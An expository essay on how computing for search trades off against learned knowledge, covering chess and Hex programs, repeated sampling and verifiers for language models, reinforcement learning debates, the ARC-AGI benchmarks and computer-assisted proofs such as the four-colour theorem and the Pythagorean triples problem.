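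Later programs provide a better test. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites an estimate that a modern chess program running on a personal computer from 1994 would have played at Kasparov's level. Better software could therefore have replaced almost all of Deep Blue's hardware. Programs have improved partly in how they evaluate positions and partly in how they choose which lines to search more deeply.

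### Programs that learn to evaluate positions

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules of the game. Given a position, its neural network estimates who will win and which moves are most worth considering. The program then builds a tree of possible continuations in steps called simulations, each of which adds a position, usually along a line that the network rates highly.

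AlphaZero beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining far fewer positions per second. Good judgement had replaced much of the search, measured by the number of positions. But AlphaZero did much more arithmetic on each position and ran on specialised chips, so the result doesn't show that it needed less computing overall.

Stockfish's developers later replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network too. The network is small and fast, so the program can still search deeply. They trained it on the judgements of an earlier version of Stockfish, which had combined search with human rules. The network could therefore capture, without searching, some of what the earlier version had needed search to find. In April 2026, Stockfish had a rating of 3652 on a leading list of chess programs, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Leela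 Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, had 3444. That gap corresponds to an expected score of about 77 percent for Stockfish against Leela. The strongest program on the list combines learned knowledge with very fast search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds, which produced 15 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the highest-rated one, without searching through the opponent's replies.

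The largest version reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It could not have done this by memorising positions, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that no one has played before. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, and that people often resign lost games while programs play on. The ratings of people and programs on the site may also not be comparable.

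The network sometimes failed to finish won games because, when several moves all looked certain to win, it switched between plans and made no progress. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the network's top five moves when the network rated all of them above 99 percent and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this. The playing program thus used a little search, but only in positions it was already winning.

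Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that rated several programs on one scale. In the table, AlphaZero and Leela use 400 simulations per move when they search, and Stockfish has 1.5 seconds.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | |
| Stockfish 16 | | 2935 |

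Search added between 440 and 480 points to each of the two self-taught networks. Leela without search was only about 50 points weaker than AlphaZero with it, so Leela's better network added nearly as much strength as 400 simulations added to AlphaZero. Leela's network is also much larger, so each evaluation takes more computation.

The tournament included a second version of Stockfish, which spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so this version also used about 1.5 seconds in total, but it scored 2711, compared with 2935 for the first version. The 224-point difference came from letting the program choose which moves to spend more time on, and it is slightly more than the Deep Blue team expected from ten times the speed.

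Better training can also extract more knowledge from the same data. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same kind of network and the same Stockfish estimates, but trained the network to treat neighbouring values as similar. The network had already solved more chess puzzles with the original training method than AlphaZero did without search, and with the new method it solved nearly as many as AlphaZero did with 400 search simulations. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the developers of Leela, describes a network designed for chess. Ruoss and colleagues report that it plays better than their own network at a similar size and with less computing.

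All of these networks still depend on search to some extent. Producing Stockfish's estimates for the training data would have taken one processor about 24 years, so the transformer's knowledge is a compressed record of a very large search. The transformer may also look ahead internally. Ruoss and colleagues found that, among networks with the same number of adjustable values, those with more layers generally played better, up to about 16 layers. They suggest that successive layers may carry out successive steps of a calculation, as a search does.

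### The exchange rate between training and search

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Andy Jones (2021) measured how much search a given amount of training replaces. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex has simple rules, and its board can be any size. An existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, which gave Jones a fixed standard for comparison. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style programs, varying the network size and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training.

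On the 9×9 board, a program with ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. This ratio held until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones measured it over little more than two fifteenfold reductions, because the largest search had 512 positions and two such reductions leave only about two.

Training is done once, but search is repeated on every move. Suppose the original training took as much compute as searching for a million moves. Ten times as much training takes the equivalent of nine million more, and then saves fourteen-fifteenths of the search on each move. The savings exceed the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. More search is therefore a better use of compute than more training unless the program will play a great many games.

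Jones had expected computation to be much more effective during play than during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He notes that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the program for every position that might arise.

Each tenfold increase in training added about 500 Elo points to a program's rating until play became perfect, so a program with twice as much training as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of their games. Jones compares this to a game of pure chance in which each player draws one random number per unit of computing and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much computing also wins two-thirds of the time in that game. Learning Hex might therefore resemble sampling strategies at random and keeping the best one, though Jones accepts that the match could be a coincidence.

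Other results from the same experiment suggest that the programs did more than sample blindly. Enlarging the board from 8×8 to 9×9 adds 17 cells, each of which can be empty or hold either player's token. This multiplies the number of possible arrangements by 3^17, or about 129 million. Yet the training needed for perfect play rose only about sevenfold with each increase in board size, so the networks must have learned patterns that apply to huge numbers of positions.

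Jones also looked for sudden jumps in performance, which might have meant that a program had discovered a key insight, but found none. This counts against the idea that good play in Hex depends on one or two great discoveries, though many small insights could produce the same smooth curve.

### Exponential computing and linear ratings

Neil Thompson and colleagues studied how performance rose with computing power over decades in two games and three practical tasks. Their chess data cover 31 programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the computing power used grew a hundred-million-fold.

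| Task | Change with ten times the computing | Observations | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 31 | 88% |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 104 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33 °F less error | 22 | 94% |
| Predicting protein shapes | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 5 | 87% |
| Finding oil (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% |

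In every row, each further gain of the same size required multiplying computing power. Thompson and colleagues contrast this with the usual assumption in economics that output grows as a power of an input, so ten times the input always multiplies output by the same factor.

For chess and Go, the contrast depends on the Elo scale, on which every 242 points multiplies the odds of winning by about four. The fitted line for chess implies a gain of about 1,900 points over the whole period, which multiplies the odds by roughly 70,000. Measured by odds, performance grows as a power of computing. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes the same relation in Connect Four and Pentago. In Hex, 500 points multiply the odds by about 18, so the odds rose faster than the amount of training, whereas in chess and Go they rose more slowly than computing power. Judged by ratings alone, all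 these games would appear to have strongly diminishing returns.

The figures for chess and Go also mix the effects of computing and knowledge. Programmers improved their methods over the same decades in which computers became faster, so fitting a line to the results counts gains from better methods as gains from computing. The estimate for a 1994 computer suggests that better software accounted for much more of the progress in chess than the 12 percent left over when 88 percent is attributed to computing.

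Experiments that change only the computing time avoid this problem but have others. When the chess program Zugzwang played against copies of itself in 1994, each doubling of speed added 109 rating points, or about 360 for a tenfold increase. But the copies had the same chess knowledge, so a difference in search could affect the results more than it would against other opponents.

In Go, computing power explains only half the variation in ratings. Go has about 130,000 possible positions after each player's first move, compared with 400 in chess, so knowing which moves to search could matter more. Some of the unexplained half is probably error, because the researchers had to infer many of the ratings from handicap games.

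### Tasks without exact rules

A game has fixed rules, a known list of legal moves and an exact result. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games against itself because a computer can apply the rules perfectly with very little computation, whereas an oil company cannot drill millions of practice wells. The rules of chess also define what counts as winning, so a program does not have to work that out. Experiments with games therefore measure the tradeoff between search and knowledge only for problems that someone has already defined completely.

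Some of these conditions hold less fully in the three practical tasks that Thompson and colleagues studied. Weather forecasters can check every prediction against the actual temperature, but their models only approximate the atmosphere. Halving the size of a model's grid cells in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing, which helps explain why small gains in accuracy require so much of it. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. If the trend stayed linear, nine more tenfold increases in computing would eliminate the error. The gains will almost certainly shrink before then, because no instrument measures the starting conditions perfectly and small measurement errors grow.

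The protein result is based on five programs, including the first two versions of AlphaFold. AlphaFold used much more computing power than earlier programs, but it also learned from known protein structures in new ways, and five programs are too few to separate the two effects.

The oil figures are the hardest to interpret. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 percentage points for each tenfold increase, its success rate should have risen by about 228 points, but a success rate can't rise by more than 100. Thompson and colleagues reconcile this with the data by estimating that drilling became 14 points harder each year as the easy sites ran out, or nearly 300 points over the same period. Both effects are much larger than any change BP could have observed, so a small error in the estimate for difficulty would greatly change the estimate for computing.

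## Experiments with many attempts by language models

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token partly at random from those it rates as likely. A model given the same problem twice therefore usually produces two different answers. In repeated sampling, a model attempts a problem n times and a verifier, such as a set of tests that a program must pass, picks out a success if there is one. The attempts are independent, so none builds on earlier ones.

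If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 0.001 of succeeding, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts succeeds is 63 percent, because 0.999^1000 is about 0.37. For small p, an even chance of at least one success takes about 0.69/p attempts, which is about 700 if one in a thousand succeeds and about 700 million if one in a billion does.

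### Problems of mixed difficulty

The chance of failing on one problem falls exponentially with more attempts. Progress on a collection of problems is much slower, because the first attempts solve the easy ones and leave the hard ones. For example, a fifth of the problems might have a 0.1 chance of being solved on each attempt, another fifth a 0.01 chance, and so on down to 0.00001.

| Attempts per problem | Share solved |
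|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts, n, makes roughly one more group of problems solvable, so the share solved grows with the logarithm of n until few problems remain. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this explanation on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with n, but the average failure rate fell much more slowly. They proved that this happens when enough problems have success rates close to zero. If the number of problems with success rate p varies as p^(b−1) near p = 0, the unsolved share eventually falls as n^(−b). With b = 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve it.

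In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of programming-contest problems with one attempt and 7.1 percent with 10,000. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9 percent of a set of real software bugs with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one. That comparison favours repeated attempts, because the benchmark's own tests identified the successful fixes, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests. Brown and colleagues also cite AlphaCode, DeepMind's earlier system for programming contests, which was still improving at a million attempts per problem.

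### Small models with many attempts

A small model uses less computing per attempt, so it can make more attempts within a fixed computing budget. Brown and colleagues gave the same budget to two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The small model solved more on two sets of mathematical word problems and one of formal proofs, but the large one nearly always did better on programming contests.

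| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

These prices reflect what companies charged in 2024 as well as how much computing the models needed, and all three models are now old.

The argument about long chains of steps suggests that repeated attempts by the small model should do worse than one attempt by the large model when a problem has enough steps. Suppose the small model gets each step right 90 percent of the time and the large model 95 percent, and that the large model costs nine times as much per attempt. On a ten-step problem, nine attempts by the small model succeed 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for one attempt by the large model. The chances are about equal at 40 steps, and at 80 steps the large model is over eight times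 as likely to succeed. This is because nine attempts can make success at most nine times as likely, while the large model's advantage compounds with every step.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. Using computing power for more attempts helps more than using it for training if the judge that picks the answer is good and the task is easy enough, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

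Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect way of choosing among the answers. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) instead measured the accuracy of the final answer in systems that combine several copies of a model. A model with 70 billion parameters answered 64.3 percent of questions correctly. The best arrangement of 8-billion-parameter models was about 13 percent less accurate with the same amount of computing. The experiment used compressed versions of the models, and compression may have hurt the smaller model more.

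### When the verifier makes mistakes

Without a verifier, most of the benefit of repeated sampling can disappear. On a set of mathematics problems, the small Llama model produced at least one right answer for 82.9 percent of problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4 percent with 10,000. But when Brown and colleagues chose the final answer by majority vote or with a model trained to score answers, accuracy rose at most from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Voting fails when a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more attempts don't fix this because they only confirm which answer is most common.

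A verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers also limits the gain. If it accepts every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

As with the town council's plans, more attempts do not change this share.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right, f = 1% | Accepted answers that are right, f = 10% |
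|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 91% |
| 10% | 92% | 53% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% |

A verifier good enough for a strong model can therefore be nearly useless for a weak one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relation for choosing training examples. When a weak model generates its own training data, the data fills up with mistakes that the verifier accepted.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured how often wrong programs pass tests, using two sets of short programming tasks. Each set's original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests showed which accepted programs really worked. In one task, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. One wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Weaker models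 produced more of these false passes. Many of them could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues then counted each working program as a gain and each faulty one that passed the tests as a loss. When the loss was four times the gain, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even if computing was free. Across many tasks, false passes become more common with more attempts because the first few attempts solve the easy tasks, and the model is rarely right on those that remain. Much of the effect came from a minority of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the limit considerably.

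Checking each answer several times helps only if the verifier's errors are random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an invented example in which 40 percent of attempts are right. A single check by an unreliable verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers and 47 percent of wrong ones, so 56 percent of accepted answers are right. But 60 percent of the wrong answers are plausible enough to pass three checks out of four. A majority vote over many checks accepts all of these, and only 50 percent of accepted answers are right. A proof checker for formal mathematics avoids the problem because it accepts only valid proofs.

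### Whether reinforcement learning adds solutions

Companies also use repeated attempts to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts each training problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or only to need fewer attempts on problems it could already solve.

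Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each problem. On one set of scientific problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because when the researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems it rarely solved, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

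A hypothetical example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose an untrained model solves each problem with probability 0.01 per attempt, and training raises that probability to 0.5 for one problem but lowers it to 0.0001 for the other. Training then raises the average success rate with one attempt from 1 to 25 percent, but lowers the average with 256 attempts from 92 to 51 percent.

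*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a mild case of the same pattern in a newer model. Training raised success on the first attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success within 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a reason why the range of solvable problems should be hard to widen. If every attempt at a problem fails, training has no successful attempt to make more likely.

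Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the usual measure hides real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256. More training on that problem cannot raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so lower its chances on other problems. They tracked problems that a model had failed 256 times in a row before training. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other problems became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, the 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the untrained model's. Failed attempts can therefore be useful too, presumably because making them less likely makes other answers more likely.

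Even 256 failed attempts do not show that a model cannot solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77 percent of the time. In *KARL* (2026), a trained model did better with two attempts than the untrained model did with sixteen. This is a large gain, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the untrained model could not catch up if given more.

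*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) has stronger evidence that training can produce new solutions. A model that reads images solved none of the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, but after training it solved about 10 percent of mazes with two turns. The trained model still did badly on the hardest mazes.

The results may conflict partly because the models had learned different things before reinforcement learning began. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) started reinforcement learning on a model that had not yet been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, and the success rate rose both on the first attempt and within 32 attempts. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) attributes some of the conflict to the length of training, which at first narrows the range of problems the model can solve and later widens it.

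Other experiments test whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In one from *Primitives and Paths* (2026), researchers taught models two functions, f and g, but never showed them f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models trained on chains of two algebra problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five. Models that had seen only single problems did not improve. So reinforcement learning can sometimes produce combinations that a model would almost never have tried, but it is still unclear how many examples of combining skills the model needs first.

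### Whether sampling from a trained model is brute force

A language model usually gives every possible text some chance, however small, so by repeated sampling it could in principle solve any problem with a short enough solution. The important question is how many attempts this takes, since, as Yue and colleagues point out, even choosing tokens completely at random would eventually find the right reasoning.

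Suppose a working program is 200 tokens long and there are 100,000 possible tokens, which allows 10^1000 different texts. Even if 10^500 of these were working programs, a blind search would need about 10^500 attempts to find one. A trained model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts reduces the search by a factor of about 10^497, and repeated attempts cover only the remaining factor of 10^3.

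The title *Large Language Monkeys* refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random would eventually produce Shakespeare's works, but the results show that the models are not much like those monkeys. Eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion adjustable values, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. On mathematics problems, one of the smallest Pythia models answered 0.27 percent correctly with one attempt and 57 percent with 10,000. Some of that gain may come from guessing, because only the final answer had to be right and a short answer is easy to get right by chance.

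Sampling from a well-trained model is not brute-force search, because each attempt draws on a great deal of knowledge. It does share one weakness with brute force, since each attempt starts over and can repeat earlier mistakes.

The models' knowledge itself came from an enormous amount of computing. Reinforcement learning in particular turns many blind or nearly blind attempts into knowledge that shortens later searches, much as training replaced search in Hex. But language models also learn from text in which people recorded the results of their own searches, and computing power alone would not have supplied those results. To separate reasoning from stored knowledge, researchers need problems where stored knowledge helps little.

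### The first two ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be to recolour the largest shape and delete the others. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

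According to *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles by brute-force program search. In this method, a person writes a library of basic operations, such as rotating a grid, cropping it or changing a colour. The computer then tries combinations of operations until one turns the first grid into the second in every example pair. With 100 operations, there are 100 million four-step programs, which a computer can test, but 10^16 eight-step programs. The search had no guidance on how to combine the operations, but a person had decided which ones were worth including. The examples are also an imperfect verifier, because a wrong program may fit all of them by chance.

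For years, larger language models did little better than smaller ones when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. In 2024, a system that retrained itself briefly on each puzzle's examples reached 53.5 percent. Models that reason at length before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, made rapid progress. Simply adding attempts seems to have limits here too. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) studied a system that explores several ideas in parallel and then writes a rule from them. Writing more versions of the rule brought diminishing returns, so exploring more varied ideas looked like a better use of computing.

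ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps, which people take about five minutes to work out. Longer rules are harder to find by program search. The best entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 percent.

Both tests had another weakness. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the tests' own system for matching numbers to colours, although the prompt didn't include it.

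### ARC-AGI-3 and the efficiency of action

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and must discover the rules and the goal. The designers tested the games with programs that chose actions at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs beat no level after the introductory one.

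The score depends on how few actions the player uses. If a typical successful person needs h actions to finish a level and the machine needs a, the machine's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

with a cap slightly above the human level. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Official runs stop at five times the human number, and later levels count for more. A machine therefore cannot earn a high score by trying everything. But only actions in the game count, so a machine may consider any number of possibilities before each move without losing points.

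In a trial contest in 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could, so that they might win by chance, and the better one scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games. At the full release of ARC-AGI-3, the best of the leading language models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent on a larger and different set of games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on that set with one harness (the software that connects a model to the game) and 99.9 percent with another.

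The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes down. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's tools to keep the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
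|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning mostly raised the score with the standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. On games solved with both harnesses, the adapter also used 49 percent fewer tokens. Keeping earlier work therefore replaced a lot of new reasoning, as the stored theorems did for the Logic Theorist.

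Astra's 62.7 percent is the right figure for comparing it on the same terms with other models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8 percent on the standard harness. The 99.9 percent is better evidence of whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar game with little trial and error, because the people who set the human standard could also remember what they had done. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that even machines that won would need far more exploration than people, and says brute-force methods still do.

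Computing was less limited. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, compared with about $13 per attempted game for the human players. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar games were in Astra's training data. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat and for the patrols' movements, and checked its predictions against the screen. Once its model of the game was accurate, Astra could search for a route without using any actions in the game. This search was practical only because Astra had first worked out the rules, since blindly trying sequences of buttons would have been hopeless.

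## Exhaustive and automated search in mathematics

Brute-force search works best in mathematics, because a computer can check a fully written-out proof quickly and almost without error. But most theorems are about infinitely many objects, and no computer can test them all. Before exhaustive search can help, someone has to reduce the theorem to a finite number of cases.

### The four-colour theorem

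According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. To prove it, mathematicians suppose that some maps need a fifth colour and consider one with the fewest countries. They then look for a list of configurations, which are clusters of neighbouring countries. The list must be unavoidable, meaning every map contains at least one configuration on it. Each configuration must also be reducible, meaning it cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, because a four-colouring of some smaller map would lead to a four-colouring of the whole map. If such a list exists, no map needs five colours.

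In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried a list of just four configurations: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. A country with three neighbours is reducible because we can remove it, colour the rest, and give it a colour its neighbours don't use. If a country has four neighbours, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in that order, no colour is free, but Kempe found a way to free one. He followed the chain of touching red and green countries from the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it frees red. If it does, it separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on the blue neighbour's side frees blue. Kempe thought a similar argument worked for five neighbours, but Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890.

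Kempe was right that his list is unavoidable, as *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* notes, and a short calculation proves it. Draw a dot for each country, join neighbouring countries with lines, and add lines until they divide the page into triangles. Euler's formula relates the numbers of dots, lines and triangles (counting the outside as one) by V − E + F = 2. Each triangle has three sides and each line borders two triangles, so E = 3V − 6. If we give every dot a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours, the charges add up to

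6V − 2E = 12.

The total is positive, so some dot has a positive charge and therefore at most five neighbours. This covers infinitely many maps at once.

Since Kempe's argument failed for five neighbours, his successors needed larger configurations. They found them by discharging, a technique that Wernicke pioneered in the early 1900s and Heesch systematised in the 1960s, according to *Acyclic List Colouring Locally Planar Graphs* (2024). Each country starts with a charge of six minus its number of neighbours, and the charges total 12. Discharging moves charge between neighbours without changing that total. Suppose every country has at least five neighbours, and no country with exactly five touches one with five or six. If each five-neighbour country gives a fifth to each neighbour, its charge falls from 1 to 0. A country with seven neighbours starts at −1 and receives at most three-fifths,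 so it stays negative, as do countries with more neighbours. The total then could not be 12, so every such map must contain a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six neighbours.

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976 with 487 discharging rules and a list of nearly 1,500 configurations. They found the list by computer, but people could check by hand that it was unavoidable. The computer was essential for checking that the configurations were reducible. Each was surrounded by a ring of up to 14 countries, and a ring of 14 has 199,291 possible colourings, counting those that differ only in the names of the colours as one. In the simplest type of check, the computer confirms that every ring colouring either extends to the countries inside or can be changed into one that does by swaps like Kempe's. A person who checked one colouring a minute for eight hours a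 day would need over a year for a single configuration of this size.

Insight therefore reduced infinitely many maps to a finite list, which no amount of computing could have done, and computing replaced centuries of routine work. Later proofs relied on insight and computing in different proportions. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) reports that the proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas in the 1990s needed only 633 configurations and 32 rules. *An unavoidable set of D-reducible configurations* (2009) used only the simplest type of reducibility, but needed 2,822 configurations and more computer time.

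Some mathematicians worried about errors in the programs or the hardware. In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of this doubt by writing a proof that Coq, a program for checking formal proofs, could verify.

### Colouring Pythagorean triples

A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered 100 dollars to anyone who could determine whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825.

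There are 2^7825 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, which is a number with 2,356 digits. Three simple arguments shrink this space.

| Argument | Colourings left |
|---|---|
| None | 2^7825 |
| Ignore numbers that belong to no triple | 2^6494 |
| Ignore triples that we can always fix afterwards | 2^3745 |
| Fix the colour of one number | 2^3744 |

The third row relies on numbers that belong to only one remaining triple. We can always colour such a number so that its triple is mixed, whatever colours the other two members have, so we can drop the triple. This may leave other numbers with only one triple, and the process repeats. The last row uses the problem's only symmetry, which is that exchanging red and blue turns any valid colouring into another. We can therefore make one number red without affecting whether a valid colouring exists. Heule and colleagues chose 2,520, which occurs in the most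 triples.

The remaining space was still far too large to check every colouring individually, so the program relied on deduction. If two members of a triple are red, the third must be blue, and that may force the colours of others. The program tentatively coloured each candidate number and estimated how many further deductions would follow. It then split the problem on a number that would lead to many deductions whether it was red or blue. This produced a million subproblems, each defined by 12 to 49 choices, which the program later split into billions of smaller ones. A second program solved these, and whenever it reached a contradiction, it recorded a rule that kept it from repeating the same failed combination of choices.

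The whole search took about 35,000 processor hours, or two days on 800 processor cores. That is at most about 2^60 trials, even if every elementary operation counts as one. The original space had 2^7,825 colourings, so brute force accounts for at most about 60 of its 7,825 doublings. The simple arguments removed 4,081, and deduction during the search removed most of the rest. These shares are rough, because many of the numbers that the simple arguments removed were easy to colour anyway.

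Almost all of this insight was about how to search rather than about Pythagorean triples, and the same methods work on timetables or circuit designs. The exception was the splitting rule, which Heule and colleagues tuned by hand for this problem. They estimated that the search would have taken 300,000 processor hours with the standard settings, which is 16 days on the same machine. More computing could therefore have replaced the tuning, but no computer could have replaced the deduction.

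Anyone can check the colouring for 7,824 in a second, but the proof that none exists for 7,825 fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which others can rebuild the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports a separate check with a formally verified program, which confirmed that the million cases cover the whole space and that none has a solution. The check assumes that the original translation of the problem into logic was correct, but the program that did this has only 19 lines.

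### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A language model can help when the aim is to construct an object, such as a large set of points with some property. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, searches for a short program that builds the object. A person first writes a scoring program and the fixed parts of the solution. FunSearch then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a few high-scoring programs from a database.
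2. A language model reads them and proposes a new version.
3. The scoring program runs the new version and discards it if it fails or breaks the rules.
4. FunSearch stores valid programs with their scores, so that good ones are more likely to serve as examples later.

It keeps several separate populations of programs and occasionally replaces the worst ones with copies from the best, so that one early success does not take over the search.

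FunSearch's best-known result is about points in eight dimensions whose coordinates are all 0, 1 or 2. There are 6,561 such points, and the task is to choose as many as possible with no three in a line, where lines wrap around from 2 to 0. The language model wrote functions that gave each point a priority. A fixed program added points in order of priority and skipped any that would complete a line. After about a million proposals, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

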